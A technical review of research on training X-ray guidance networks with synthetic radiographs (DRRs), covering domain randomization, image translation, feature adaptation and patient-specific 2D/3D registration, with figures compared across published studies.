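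In *Projection-Domain Sensitivity Analysis of Vertebral DRRs Under Intrinsic Calibration Perturbation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated calibration errors without using a trained network. They projected vertebrae with the correct settings, then again with the assumed detector centre shifted and the focal length (the distance from source to detector, measured in pixels) wrong by 100 to 500 pixels out of about 4,500. In the front view, the Dice score for overlap between the correct and incorrect outlines stayed above 0.997. In the side view, it fell from 0.995 at the smallest error to 0.973 at the largest. Individual parts of a vertebra can shift visibly even when the score is this high. The vertebra was at a different distance from the detector in each view, so the difference in scores between views may not apply to other C-arms.

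Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' software can resample a real image to the geometry its network expects only if it has the true settings, which normally come from the image file. They leave the problem of missing or unreliable file data to future work.

Unusual views are a smaller problem when training on synthetic images than on real ones, because a renderer can produce any view. Butoi and colleagues tested their model on 213 DeepFluoro images from two cadavers and got an average Dice score of 0.915. A network trained on 70 real images from other cadavers in the same collection scored 0.866, and they attribute its lower score to the small training set and the wide range of angles. Their model still did worse on the lower spine in angled views, scoring 0.840 within 15° of the front view but 0.751 beyond 25°, where the spine looks shorter and smaller. Scores for the hips, femurs and sacrum stayed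 within 0.05 of their front-view values.

### A body that has changed since the scan

Six numbers describe the pose of the C-arm only if the anatomy keeps its shape. In one of the DeepFluoro examples that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show, the left femur has moved between the CT scan and the X-ray, so no single pose can align both the femur and the pelvis. Their renderer can draw one labelled bone at a time, which lets the software register the pelvis alone, but someone has to separate the bones in the scan first.

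In fracture surgery, the CT scan shows the broken pieces out of place, and the surgeon moves them back before inserting a screw. Each piece then needs its own pose, and a planned screw path that crosses the fracture may no longer fit the scanned bone. Soft organs are harder still because they bend. Borghesi and colleagues list breathing, the gas surgeons pump into the abdomen, and handling during surgery as causes of movement.

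Surgeons also remove bone and close off vessels. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested their software on 122 X-rays from 50 neurosurgery patients. Some images showed openings in the skull or blocked vessels that were absent from the earlier scan, and some scans covered only part of the head. The median error was 1.2 mm, and a quarter of the images had errors above 1.9 mm. In an earlier version of the study, two clinicians judged the alignments by eye, and one accepted all of them while the other accepted 92.6%.

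These results are encouraging, but the skull is a favourable case because it is a single rigid structure and most of it remains in place after a surgeon opens a small part. The studies also give no separate error for the images with surgical changes, so large errors in a few of them would barely affect the median.

Real and synthetic images also differ when the scan covers only part of the body. The renderer treats everything outside the scan as empty, so the DRR stops at the edge of the scanned region while the real image continues past it. A network may use that artificial edge as a cue to the pose.

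Disease can change the image even when the organs stay in place. In pneumonia, fluid makes the lungs denser, so they look less like the healthy lungs in most training scans. To account for this, Butoi and colleagues multiplied the attenuation of each organ by a random factor between 0.1 and 4 in some of the training images. They tested the effect on 952 real chest X-rays. The Dice score for healthy lungs hardly changed, from 0.945 to 0.946. In patients with pneumonia it rose from 0.894 to 0.914, and the number of the 711 images scoring below 0.85 fell from 122 to 50. These were diagnostic X-rays rather than fluoroscopy, but the test is a rare direct measurement of how much a difference in the patient's body reduces accuracy.

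### When the labels follow different rules

A model can also score badly on real images because the people who labelled them defined a structure differently from the synthetic labels. A projected lung label normally includes every pixel whose ray passes through lung tissue, even behind the heart or below the top of the diaphragm, but people who label chest X-rays usually outline only the part of the lung they can see.

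If the projected lung contains all of the visible lung and is 25% larger, a model that reproduces the projected outline perfectly would get a Dice score of only 2/(1 + 1.25) = 0.89 against labels of the visible lung. Butoi and colleagues reduce this mismatch by leaving out pixels whose rays pass through only a little lung. In their tests, they also remove any predicted lung that overlaps the predicted liver or spleen.

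Projected labels can assign the same pixel to both the femur and the hip bone, but the labels in one of the hip datasets that Butoi and colleagues used allow only one structure per pixel. Before comparing the predictions with the labels, they assigned overlapping pixels to the femur in both.

The mismatch may be larger for disease. For example, Gao and colleagues trained a COVID-19 model with labels from CT scans but tested it against labels from X-rays. The model found 76% of the labelled lesion area, close to the 81% found by a model trained on real X-rays. But only 48% of the area it marked matched the test labels, compared with 74% for the other model. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real lesions missing from the test labels, and the score does not distinguish these from true errors.

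Different labelling rules don't explain every poor result. *AnyCXR* (2025) tested FluoroSAM, which was trained on synthetic X-rays and outlines whichever structure the user names. For the lungs in front views, its Dice score was 0.600 on synthetic images and 0.209 on real ones. Different rules for outlining the lung could explain only a small part of that drop.

Making DRRs look more realistic can introduce label errors. Butoi and colleagues used an AI image editor to make DRRs look like clinical X-rays and instructed it to leave the anatomy unchanged. In unusual views, the editor sometimes replaced the anatomy with something like a chest seen from the front, but the labels still described the original anatomy. An automatic check removed about 4% of the edited images.

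### What better physics could remove

A more accurate simulation can only work with what the CT scan contains or what developers add to it.

| Difference | Does the CT record it? | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum, scatter, noise | It records enough to estimate them | More complete physics and a model of the detector |
| The manufacturer's processing | No | The manufacturer's software, or real images from that machine |
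| Detail finer than a voxel | No | A sharper scan |
| Instruments and new implants | No | A digital model of each object |
| Collimation, shifted detector, zoom | No | Accurate settings from the C-arm |
| Moved joints, reduced fractures, removed bone, closed vessels | No | A new scan during surgery, or simulated changes to the old one |
| Anatomy outside the scan | No | A scan that covers more of the body |

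Developers can simulate a bent hip or a missing piece of bone before rendering, but they have to guess which changes will occur. Many instead alter the finished synthetic radiograph at random, which takes less work but is less realistic.

Chen and Kong measured how much different kinds of random changes to the training images help. They trained a network on DRRs from several people, fine-tuned it on DRRs of each test patient, and then registered real images. The first group of changes altered brightness, contrast, noise and blur. The next mainly varied the geometry, by shifting the detector centre, changing the zoom and rotating the image, but also made the brightness uneven. Another group covered parts of the image with blocks and lines or narrowed the field of view. The table shows the sub-millimetre success rate as they added each group to the initial training.

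| Random changes in the initial training | DeepFluoro | Ljubljana |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Appearance | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Appearance and geometry | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Appearance, geometry, and covered or cropped areas | 84.7% | 85.0% |

Geometry added at least as much as appearance on both datasets, which suggests that realistic-looking images alone would not close the gap. But the figures don't rank the causes reliably, because Chen and Kong added the groups in one fixed order and each new group had fewer failures left to correct. The gain from the last step also rests on very few cases, equivalent to five or six of the 366 DeepFluoro images and less than one of the 20 Ljubljana images. The DeepFluoro hips had no implants, so the small gain from covering parts of the image is weak evidence about how such a network would perform around metal.

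## How much accuracy does the difference in appearance cost, and what recovers it?

Appearance is the easiest difference between synthetic and real images to isolate, because researchers can render a DRR at the exact pose of a real X-ray and keep everything else the same. The resulting loss of accuracy varies greatly between networks. A network that finds landmarks on the hip lost less than a millimetre of accuracy when trained on realistic synthetic images instead of real ones. A network that reconstructs the spine almost always failed on real images until its developers adapted it to them.

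### Same hips, same poses, different look

The hip result comes from *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms* (Gao, Killeen and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the SyntheX study. They used the reference pose of each of the 366 real DeepFluoro images, taken from six cadavers, to render the same hip from the same position with a simple ray caster, with xReg's threshold, and with DeepDRR, which models the X-ray spectrum, scatter and noise. Together with the real images, this gave them four sets of 366 images with identical anatomy, views and labels.

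They trained the same type of network on each set to outline six bone structures and find 14 landmarks. In each round they trained on images of five cadavers and tested on real images of the sixth. Each round had 255 to 342 images for training and validation.

The table gives the mean landmark error on real images, in millimetres. The error is measured within the image, so it leaves out depth. "Regular" and "strong" are the study's two levels of domain randomization. The last two columns come from the 2022 preprint, whose figures other papers may still quote.

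| Training images | Published, regular | Published, strong | Preprint, regular | Preprint, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fluoroscopy | 6.90 | 6.46 | 8.93 | 8.15 |
| DeepDRR | 7.59 | 6.44 | 12.62 | 9.05 |
| Thresholded DRR (xReg) | 6.83 | 7.18 | 14.54 | 12.25 |
| Simple DRR | 8.23 | 10.50 | 16.22 | 20.55 |

In the published results, models trained on DeepDRR images with strong randomization did as well as models trained on real images. Their outlines were also about equally good, with Dice scores of 0.80 and 0.79. With regular randomization, training on DeepDRR images instead of real ones increased the error by 0.7 mm, and training on simple DRRs increased it by 1.3 mm. In the preprint, these increases were 3.7 mm and 7.3 mm.

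In the preprint, Gao and colleagues used a U-Net, a standard convolutional network. For the published version they switched to TransUNet, which adds a transformer and was pretrained on other images. They also changed how they scored the networks. In the preprint, they scored each network on the 90% of landmarks it was most confident about. In the published version, they counted a landmark only if the network's output closely resembled the bright spot it had learned to produce. Because they changed the network and the scoring at once, we can't tell from the two versions how much each change mattered. Newer networks are probably less sensitive to appearance. In 2018, the landmark model that Unberath and colleagues trained on simple DRRs failed outright on real cadaver images.

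The published score excludes low-confidence landmarks, so it could overstate the accuracy of a network that produces many of them. This effect seems small here, because the widths of the reported confidence intervals imply that each network in the matched experiment kept between about 2,600 and 2,900 landmarks. The network trained on simple DRRs with strong randomization kept the fewest.

The ranking of the three renderers is less certain than Gao and colleagues suggest when they write that DeepDRR consistently outperformed the other two. With regular randomization, thresholded DRRs gave a lower landmark error than DeepDRR, although their outlines were slightly worse (0.76 against 0.78). In the preprint, simple DRRs also gave a lower error than DeepDRR under regular randomization when the networks received smaller images of 180 × 180 pixels (13.12 mm against 14.33 mm). DeepDRR led in most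 of the comparisons with strong randomization. All of these landmarks come from six bodies, so differences of a few tenths of a millimetre might not recur in six others.

### Why random changes help, and when they hurt

Domain randomization makes superficial cues unreliable by randomly altering each training image every time it is used. The regular version, for example, scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and raises them to a random power between 0.7 and 1.3, so a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.41 to 0.62. It also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 10% of the image's brightness range.

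If the femoral head always has the same shade of grey in the original DRRs, a network could learn to look for that shade, and it would do well on other DRRs. Once the shade varies at random, relying on it produces errors, so training moves the network towards cues that the changes leave intact, such as the round outline of the bone. If those cues also exist in real X-rays, the network is more likely to work on them. The method needs no real images, but the developers have to guess which changes to include, and a change that removes the useful cues makes the task harder for no benefit.

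Strong randomization probably made simple DRRs worse because bone already stands out poorly in them. Blurring the images, covering them with specks or flattening their contrast can hide the few edges that the network needs. Gao and colleagues give this explanation, and the preprint's results fit it well, since the Dice score for simple DRRs fell from 0.69 to 0.57 along with landmark accuracy. In the published version, however, the Dice score rose from 0.69 to 0.73 while landmark accuracy fell. Faint bone should make both segmentation and landmark detection harder, so the explanation may be incomplete.

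For the other image types, strong randomization had a mixed effect on the mean error but reduced the spread more consistently. The standard deviation fell from 13.80 to 7.05 mm for DeepDRR, from 9.39 to 7.93 mm for thresholded DRRs, and from 10.69 to 8.21 mm for real images, and also from 14.18 to 12.34 mm for simple DRRs. A standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some landmarks are very far off, and these matter more to a surgeon than a small change in the average.

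### Translating DRRs into realistic X-rays

Domain adaptation uses real images during training. CycleGAN, one of the two methods in SyntheX, gives images of one kind the look of another. It needs a collection of each kind, but the images don't have to be in matching pairs.

CycleGAN trains four networks together. One generator, G, turns a DRR into an imitation of a real X-ray. A second generator, F, turns a real X-ray into an imitation of a DRR. Two discriminators, one for each kind of image, classify images as genuine or imitation. As the discriminators improve, the generators learn to produce imitations that the discriminators misclassify. Over time, the imitations take on the noise, contrast and sharpness of genuine images.

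With only this competition, G could ignore its input and return any convincing X-ray. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes any difference between an image and the version that comes back after a round trip:

L_cyc = ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a DRR, y is a real X-ray, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. After training G, the developers pass every DRR through it and train the landmark network on the translated images, using the labels of the original DRRs.

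Those labels remain correct only if G leaves the anatomy in place, and the cycle loss can't guarantee that. If G moved every femoral head 5 mm to the left and F moved it back, the round trip would reproduce the original image perfectly, but every label for that landmark would be 5 mm off. The discriminators might not penalize the shift either, since a slightly shifted hip still looks like a plausible X-ray.

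*Development of an Unpaired Deep Neural Network for Synthesizing X-ray Fluoroscopic Images* describes a radiotherapy network that, despite the title, was trained on pairs, each with a DRR and a real fluoroscopic image of the same lung patient. The organs had often moved between the CT scan and the treatment, so comparing the two images pixel by pixel would have been misleading. The training instead used a style loss, which compares their textures regardless of where the structures lie. As a further safeguard, it included an identity loss, which penalizes the network for changing an image that already has the target look.

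On 100 test images from 28 patients, translation reduced the average pixel difference between the synthetic and real images from 0.32 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. The translated images kept the anatomy of the DRR, in one case including bowel gas that was present during the CT scan but gone by treatment. This is correct for training data, because the labels describe the CT scan. But the network couldn't add objects that were missing from the scan, such as the patient's call-button cable, and it sometimes drew a metal marker where there was none.

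The study measured how closely the images resembled real ones but did not involve training a guidance model on them. A closer resemblance may bring little benefit. Gao and colleagues note that earlier work found translated images closer to real X-rays, but in their own tests translation performed only marginally better than randomization. The radiotherapy network's developers also trained it on images from one hospital's equipment and have not yet tested it on another hospital's.

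### Aligning features instead of images

The other method in SyntheX, adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), changes how the landmark network responds to images rather than changing the images themselves. The network trains on labelled DRRs and unlabelled real X-rays. A discriminator classifies each of the network's outputs as coming from a DRR or a real X-ray. Training penalizes the network when the discriminator correctly identifies an output as coming from a real X-ray, so the network learns to respond to both kinds of image in the same way.

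The network could avoid the penalty by discarding most of the information in every image. To prevent this, a decoder has to rebuild the original image from the same output. The total loss is

L = L_outline + L_landmark + 0.001 × L_adversarial + 0.01 × L_reconstruction

The first two terms need labels, so only the DRRs contribute to them.

Gao and colleagues tested both methods on the matched sets and excluded the held-out cadaver from the adaptation as well. The table gives the published landmark errors in millimetres.

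| Training images | No adaptation | CycleGAN | ADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDRR, regular randomization | 7.59 | 6.57 | 7.33 |
| DeepDRR, strong randomization | 6.44 | 6.62 | 6.41 |
| Simple DRR, regular randomization | 8.23 | 7.35 | 7.82 |
| Simple DRR, strong randomization | 10.50 | 8.66 | 10.38 |

With regular randomization, CycleGAN recovered about 1 mm of accuracy for both types of DRR, and ADDA recovered less. With strong randomization, neither method meaningfully improved accuracy for DeepDRR. For this task, a developer with realistic DRRs could therefore get about the same accuracy from either strong randomization or CycleGAN.

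The methods differ greatly in the data and work they require. CycleGAN needs a varied collection of real images and an extra stage of training with large networks. ADDA is sensitive to settings such as the design of the discriminator and how often it updates, and settings that work for one task may not work for another. With either method, a new C-arm or a redesigned instrument may require new real images and retraining. Randomization avoids these problems. Gao and colleagues used one graphics card to generate 10,000 synthetic hip images in about two hours and train a network on them in about five.

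Adaptation has also helped with registration. Jaganathan (2023), in *Self Supervised 2D3D Registration for X Ray to CT Image Fusion*, combined training on simulated X-rays with adaptation of both images and features, without labelled real images. The method registered real X-rays with an average error of 1.83 mm and a success rate of 90.1%, which was 23.9% higher than that of comparable annotation-free methods.

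Still, most developers of registration models don't use a dedicated adaptation module. Borghesi and colleagues found one in only nine of their 41 studies. One of these modules trains the network to produce similar features for real and synthetic images paired at identical poses. This constraint is more direct than ADDA's because it compares the same anatomy in the same view, but it requires finding the pose of each real image first. Other studies replace the image with something that looks alike in both domains, such as an outline of the organs or vessels. The registration network then never receives raw pixel values, though it depends on whatever produced the outline.

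### Does synthetic training match real training?

In the matched experiment it did, at least for finding landmarks and outlining bones with about 300 training images. Gao and colleagues go further and report that a larger synthetic set outperforms real training data. For this test they used CT scans of 20 other people and rendered each from 500 random poses, for a total of 10,000 images. (The methods section of the same paper gives 18,000 for training and 2,000 for validation.)

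With strong randomization, the network trained on the larger set had a mean landmark error of 5.95 mm (standard deviation 3.52 mm) on the 366 real images, compared with 6.46 mm (standard deviation 8.21 mm) for the network trained on real images. Their Dice scores were 0.86 and 0.79, respectively. In the preprint, the landmark errors were 6.29 mm and 8.15 mm, respectively.

The advantage in outlining bones is statistically strong (p = 0.00002), but the advantage in locating landmarks is no longer significant, with p = 0.14 compared with 0.032 in the preprint. The landmark advantage also depends heavily on two of the 14 landmarks, the bony points at the front of the left and right hip bones. The network trained on real images missed these by an average of 12.62 and 13.50 mm, compared with 6.85 and 9.05 mm for the network trained on synthetic images. The simple average error over the other 12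 landmarks is 5.6 mm for synthetic training and 5.9 mm for real training. The network trained on real images was more accurate on five landmarks, including all four near the joint at the front of the pelvis.

Those two points are also among the landmarks whose appearance changes most with the viewing angle, according to Gao and colleagues. A network trained on thousands of random views should handle them better than one trained on a few hundred, whether the images are synthetic or real.

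Gao and colleagues also trained on smaller synthetic sets:

| Training images | Landmark error (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, about 300 | 6.46 | 8.21 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 | 6.61 | 7.27 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic, 2,000 | 6.56 | 4.78 | 0.81 |
| Synthetic, 5,000 | 5.82 | 4.52 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic, 10,000 | 5.95 | 3.52 | 0.86 |

The mean landmark error hardly changed between 5,000 and 10,000 images, but the standard deviation kept falling, so the added data mainly reduced the number or size of the large errors. The table can't show whether the extra images, people or views were responsible. If each smaller set kept all 500 images from every scan it used, the set of 1,000 came from only two people, and the variety of anatomy increased along with the number of images.

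The experiment had no set of real images as large as the synthetic one. The network trained on real images had learned from five cadavers, and nobody knows how it would have done with 20 cadavers and 10,000 images. The experiment supports the claim that synthetic images can make up for a shortage of real ones, but not that they would beat real images if both were plentiful.

The results on the other two tasks fit this reading. For the flexible surgical robot, synthetic training used 28,000 images and real training about 210 in each round. In the published version, the network trained on synthetic images outlined the robot with a Dice score of 0.92 (up from 0.86 in the preprint), compared with 0.41 for the network trained on real images. Both networks located the ends of the robot with an average error of about 1.1 or 1.2 mm, but the standard deviation was 0.88 mm for synthetic training and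 2.49 mm for real training. It is odd that the network trained on real images outlined the robot so poorly when it located the ends this well. Its training set may have been too small for it to learn the outline, which includes 27 notches along the robot's body.

For COVID-19 lesions, real chest X-rays were plentiful, with about 2,360 available for training in each round. Training on them gave a higher Dice score than training on synthetic images (0.74 versus 0.55), even though the synthetic set had 18,000 images from 143 CT scans. The mismatch between the training and test labels probably explains part of this difference, but nobody has measured how much.

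To check whether their hip network depended on one brand of machine, Gao and colleagues also tested it on 60 images of a seventh cadaver taken with a Brainlab Loop-X. The landmark error was 6.16 mm and the Dice score was 0.84, close to the results on the Siemens C-arm. This is encouraging, but one cadaver can't represent the range of patients a hospital sees.

An average error of 6 mm is far too large to steer a drill, but it can be small enough to start a registration search, which then finds the pose more precisely. Gao and colleagues consider their accuracy sufficient for this because an earlier network with a mean error of 5.0 mm had been.

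### Making real X-rays look synthetic

A developer can make the real X-ray look like a DRR just before the model reads it, instead of making DRRs look real. *End-To-End Convolutional Neural Network for 3D Reconstruction of Knee Bones* (2020) describes an early use of this idea. It restyled 28 pairs of real knee X-rays and passed them to a network trained on synthetic images. It had no 3D scans of those knees, so it could check the reconstructed bones only against outlines that experts had drawn on the X-rays.

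*Domain adaptation strategies for 3D reconstruction of the lumbar spine* (Jecklin, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach against actual 3D anatomy. Its model, X23D, builds a 3D model of each vertebra in the lower back from about four fluoroscopic images, without a preoperative CT scan. It extracts features from each image, projects them back into a shared 3D grid using the C-arm's pose, and uses a second network to turn the grid into a solid shape.

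The model was trained on 84,000 deliberately simple DRRs from 604 CT scans. The software that generated them removed everything below 0 HU to emphasize bone, and did not simulate scatter or noise.

To measure the effect of appearance, they collected 1,017 pairs of real and synthetic images from 13 cadavers. They placed 14 steel balls in the frozen soft tissue around each spine and took a CT scan. They then took X-rays with a Siemens C-arm, turning it about 3° at a time through most views. They calculated the pose for each X-ray from the positions of the balls in the X-ray and the CT scan, and rendered a DRR from that pose. The projected and observed positions of the balls differed by 0.16 mm on average. Software then painted over the balls in the X-rays so that no network could use them as a cue. They used the images from ten cadavers for training and those from the other three for testing.

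When Jecklin and colleagues gave real X-rays directly to the model, it almost always failed. They scored how closely each predicted surface followed the true one, from 0 to 1. Almost no reconstruction from untreated X-rays scored above 0.6, while most reconstructions from the matching DRRs did. In one example, the score was 0.08 with real X-rays and 0.76 with DRRs from the same poses.

They tried two remedies. The first was transfer learning, in which they continued training the model on the real images. The second left the model unchanged and put a translator, Pix2Pix, in front of it. Like CycleGAN, Pix2Pix has a generator and a discriminator, but it learns from paired images and also compares each translated X-ray pixel by pixel with the matching DRR. During training, this comparison directly penalizes the translator for moving a bone, which CycleGAN's round trip does not.

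| Input | Surface score | Dice score | Average surface error (mm) | Surface score with known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays, translated | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Real X-rays, retrained model | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Matching DRRs | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Both remedies recovered most of the loss. The last column is from a test in which Jecklin and colleagues told the model exactly where each vertebra was, instead of having it estimate the position from the images. Combining these figures with their tests on purely synthetic data gives a rough breakdown of the error. The model scored 0.85 on DRRs of new people from the CT collection, 0.79 on DRRs of the test cadavers, 0.73 on translated real X-rays of the same cadavers, and 0.62 on those X-rays when it also had to estimate the position. The change of people and views therefore lowered the score by about 0.06,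 the difference in appearance that remained after translation lowered it by about another 0.06, and estimating the position lowered it by 0.11.

Jecklin and colleagues chose to translate X-rays into DRRs partly because an X-ray contains more detail than a simple DRR, so the translator mostly has to remove information rather than invent it. They also expected this to make new C-arms easier to support, since developers would need to update only the translator. In a further test on six cadavers, they applied a translator trained on images from one Siemens machine to images from two Ziehm C-arms. The surface scores were 0.65 to 0.73, about the same as on the Siemens. So adaptation doesn't always need repeating for a new machine, but this result covers only ten vertebrae from three cadavers, and the researchers call it preliminary.

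The translator has to run during the operation, which is a drawback because any bone edge it removed or invented would go straight into the model the surgeon sees. With CycleGAN, a translation error affects only one of thousands of training images.

The surface error averaged just under 1 mm, but it also varied widely within a vertebra. The worst errors, up to 9 mm, were mostly at the tips of the bony projections at the sides and back. The pedicles, the narrow bridges of bone that hold the screws, were often accurate to well below 1 mm in the examples Jecklin and colleagues examined. The main test set contained only 15 vertebrae from three cadavers, although each vertebra was reconstructed 100 times from different combinations of images.

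The method still depends on conditions that an operating room may not provide. Jecklin and colleagues placed an object with 14 metal beads next to the body to work out how the C-arm had moved between images. They had not trained the model on images with screws or wires. They tested it on cadavers, which don't breathe, and they cite measurements of up to 1.4 mm of breathing movement in the lower back, more than the model's average surface error. Several of the researchers also have a financial interest in the method, through the company X23D AG or pending patents. *Artificial Intelligence in Intraoperative Imaging and Navigation for Spine Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes a later laboratory study of X23D for surgical navigation, which also did not involve living patients.

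## Does training on the patient's own scan solve the problem?

Training on the patient's own scan removes the difference in anatomy between the training data and the patient, but not differences that arise after the scan, such as a bent hip or a new screw. The networks still make errors of several centimetres on real images, so the method depends on pose refinement to correct them.

### Fitting a network to one patient in minutes

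A patient-specific model trains on DRRs of the one patient it will be used on, while a patient-agnostic model trains on DRRs of many people and is then used on new patients.

DiffPose, which Gopalakrishnan presented in 2024, trains a separate network for each patient on DRRs of that patient's scan. The network estimates the pose for the real X-ray, and the software then refines that estimate.

A network trained on the patient's own scan only has to recognise the anatomy in that scan, so developers want it to memorise its training data, which they normally try to prevent.

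DiffPose needed hours of training for each patient, which rules it out for emergencies such as a stroke. Its successor, xvr, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2025, cuts this to five minutes by doing most of the training in advance. For the pelvis, they aligned 178 CT scans of hospital patients to one template, so that the same six numbers described the same view of every patient. They then trained a patient-agnostic network on DRRs of these scans for 48 hours. When a new patient arrives, the software aligns the new scan to the template and fine-tunes the network, continuing its training on DRRs of that scan alone.

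The pretraining scans don't have to be of the same type as the patient's. For brain blood vessels, the team had no large collection of scans like those in the Ljubljana set, so they pretrained on MR scans of 61 healthy people. The pretrained network was off by a median of 130.7 mm on the real Ljubljana images. The first round of fine-tuning cut the average error from about 130 mm to 60 mm.

Training from scratch is still useful for patients with very unusual anatomy, such as organs mirrored left to right. *GaussianReg*, another patient-specific method aimed at emergencies, is accurate to about 10 mm after ten minutes of training.

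### How much the patient's own scan adds

The table shows xvr's results on the 366 real DeepFluoro images in the first version of the study, from March 2025. The errors are median mTREs before refinement.

| Source of the starting pose | Training for each patient | Starting error | Below 1 mm after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed standard view | None | 342.7 mm | 7.6% |
| Patient-agnostic network | None | 67.4 mm | 41.5% |
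| Patient-specific network, from scratch | 12 hours | 31.7 mm | 42.9% |
| Patient-specific network, fine-tuned | 5 minutes | 37.1 mm | 44.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the error in the starting pose, but it brought the final error below 1 mm on only about nine more images. The patient-agnostic network did almost as well because refinement uses the patient's own scan in every case. Once the starting pose is close enough for the search to succeed, a more accurate one improves the result little. With the fine-tuned networks and refinement, the error fell below 1 mm on five of the 20 Ljubljana images (25%).

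The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to the project's website, MIT CSAIL's *X-ray to Volume Registration*. A later version of the preprint by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaces the earlier figures.

| | March 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFluoro, starting error after fine-tuning | 37.1 mm | 53.6 mm |
| DeepFluoro, below 1 mm after refinement | 44.0% | 40.9% |
| DeepFluoro, the same without fine-tuning | 41.5% | 31.2% |
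| Ljubljana, below 1 mm after refinement | 25% | 35% |

Fine-tuning matters more in the new figures. It adds almost ten percentage points on DeepFluoro, and without it the error doesn't fall below 1 mm on any Ljubljana image. The later version also reports results on X-rays of the femur. There, the fine-tuned networks' initial estimates were 74.7 mm off and refinement didn't bring the error below 1 mm on any image, so the precision on the pelvis doesn't carry over to every bone.

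In July 2026, Chen and Kong found a much larger benefit from fine-tuning on up to 20,000 DRRs of each test patient. The table gives their results on DeepFluoro after refinement. The last column is the error that the worst 5% of images exceeded.

| Share of fine-tuning data | Training for each patient | Below 1 mm | Median mTRE | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19.6% | 4.50 mm | 22.63 mm |
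| 10% | 2 minutes | 42.4% | 2.78 mm | 15.86 mm |
| 25% | 6 minutes | 60.9% | 0.92 mm | 8.94 mm |
| 50% | 13 minutes | 74.3% | 0.75 mm | 1.67 mm |
| All | 28 minutes | 84.7% | 0.55 mm | 1.58 mm |
| No pretraining, from scratch | 20.7 hours | 86.1% | 0.51 mm | 1.42 mm |

Half an hour of fine-tuning did nearly as well as a day of training from scratch. Stopping early is risky because, after six minutes, one image in 20 was still off by about 9 mm or more, even though the median error was already below 1 mm.

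Part of the reason fine-tuning matters so much here is that the refinement stage also relies on trained networks. xvr scores the match between the X-ray and the DRR with a fixed formula. Chen and Kong use networks that turn each image into a grid of feature vectors, map the vectors onto a sphere, and add up the disagreement between them:

ε(T) = Σᵤ (1 − Φ_DRR(u, T) · Φ_X-ray(u))

Here u is a location in the image, T is the pose used for the DRR, and each Φ is a unit vector. A location contributes 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The search changes T to reduce ε. During training, the software renders one DRR at the correct pose and another at a wrong one. It randomly alters the first, which stands in for the real X-ray, but not the second. The networks learn to produce a score whose gradient leads from the wrong pose to the correct one despite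 the difference in appearance.

These networks need to adapt to the patient too. When Chen and Kong fine-tuned only the network that proposes the starting pose, 68.5% of the DeepFluoro images had an error below 1 mm. Fine-tuning only the networks behind the match score gave 76.8%, and fine-tuning both gave 83.9%. Also adapting a module that processes the CT scan raised this to 84.7%.

The pretraining data probably explain some of the difference as well. For each DeepFluoro cadaver, Chen and Kong pretrained on the CT scans of the other five, whereas xvr's pelvic network learned from 178 people. A patient-agnostic network trained on only five pelvises has little basis for handling a sixth, so Chen and Kong's 19.6% is weak evidence that patient-agnostic models can't work.

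The success rates in the two papers aren't comparable, because the papers differ in more than the method they test. In Chen and Kong's comparison, DiffPose brings the error below 1 mm on 83.1% of DeepFluoro images, about twice the rate that its successor, xvr, reaches in the xvr study.

### The patients a shared network handles worst

A median over all images can hide patients for whom a network fails most of the time. To look for such failures, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared xvr with the supervised landmark network of Grupp and colleagues, which learns from real, hand-annotated X-rays. In each round, the landmark network trained on five of the DeepFluoro cadavers and estimated poses for the sixth.

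Across all images, the landmark network's starting poses were off by a median of 52.1 mm, compared with 37.1 mm for the fine-tuned xvr networks. The difference was much larger on the three hardest cadavers, and the table gives the median starting error for each in millimetres. Here too, the later version's figures replace the earlier ones.

| | Hardest three, March 2025 | Hardest three, later version |
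|---|---|---|
| xvr, fine-tuned | 29.1, 44.8, 26.5 | 49.3, 39.3, 41.7 |
| Landmark network | 64.5, 81.4, 161.5 | 122.2, 233.4, 307.0 |

The landmark network did worst on unusual views. In one example, the operator had tilted the C-arm steeply towards the patient's head, and the network produced an implausible pose. The few hundred real training images include hardly any views like this. A patient-specific network has been trained on thousands of them, all of that patient's pelvis.

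This comparison is good evidence that xvr is more consistent from one patient to the next. It doesn't isolate the effect of the patient's own scan, because the landmark network was also trained on far fewer images, a narrower range of views and a different task. xvr's patient-agnostic network was trained on many images and a wide range of views, but not on the patient's scan. In the March 2025 version, this network's median error of 67.4 mm was worse than the landmark network's. It made fewer very large errors, though, with a quarter of its images off by more than 81.4 mm, compared with 98.5 mm for the landmark network.

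Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also report that xvr improves on earlier methods by an order of magnitude, but most of that improvement probably comes from the refinement step rather than the patient-specific network. xvr achieved sub-millimetre results in 44.0% of images, against 3.3% for the landmark network, but the two methods refined their starting poses differently. xvr used a differentiable renderer, while the landmark network's poses went to xReg, whose search doesn't use gradients. When both searches started from the same fixed view, the differentiable renderer succeeded in 7.6% of images and xReg in 0.3%. The patient-agnostic network also reached 41.5% with the differentiable renderer, despite its larger median starting error.

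### Is the gap between synthetic and real images insignificant?

In the March 2025 version, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call the shift from synthetic to real X-rays "insignificant for this task". They reason that networks trained only on DRRs gave starting poses for real X-rays that were good enough for refinement to reach sub-millimetre accuracy. The sentence no longer appears in the main text of the later version.

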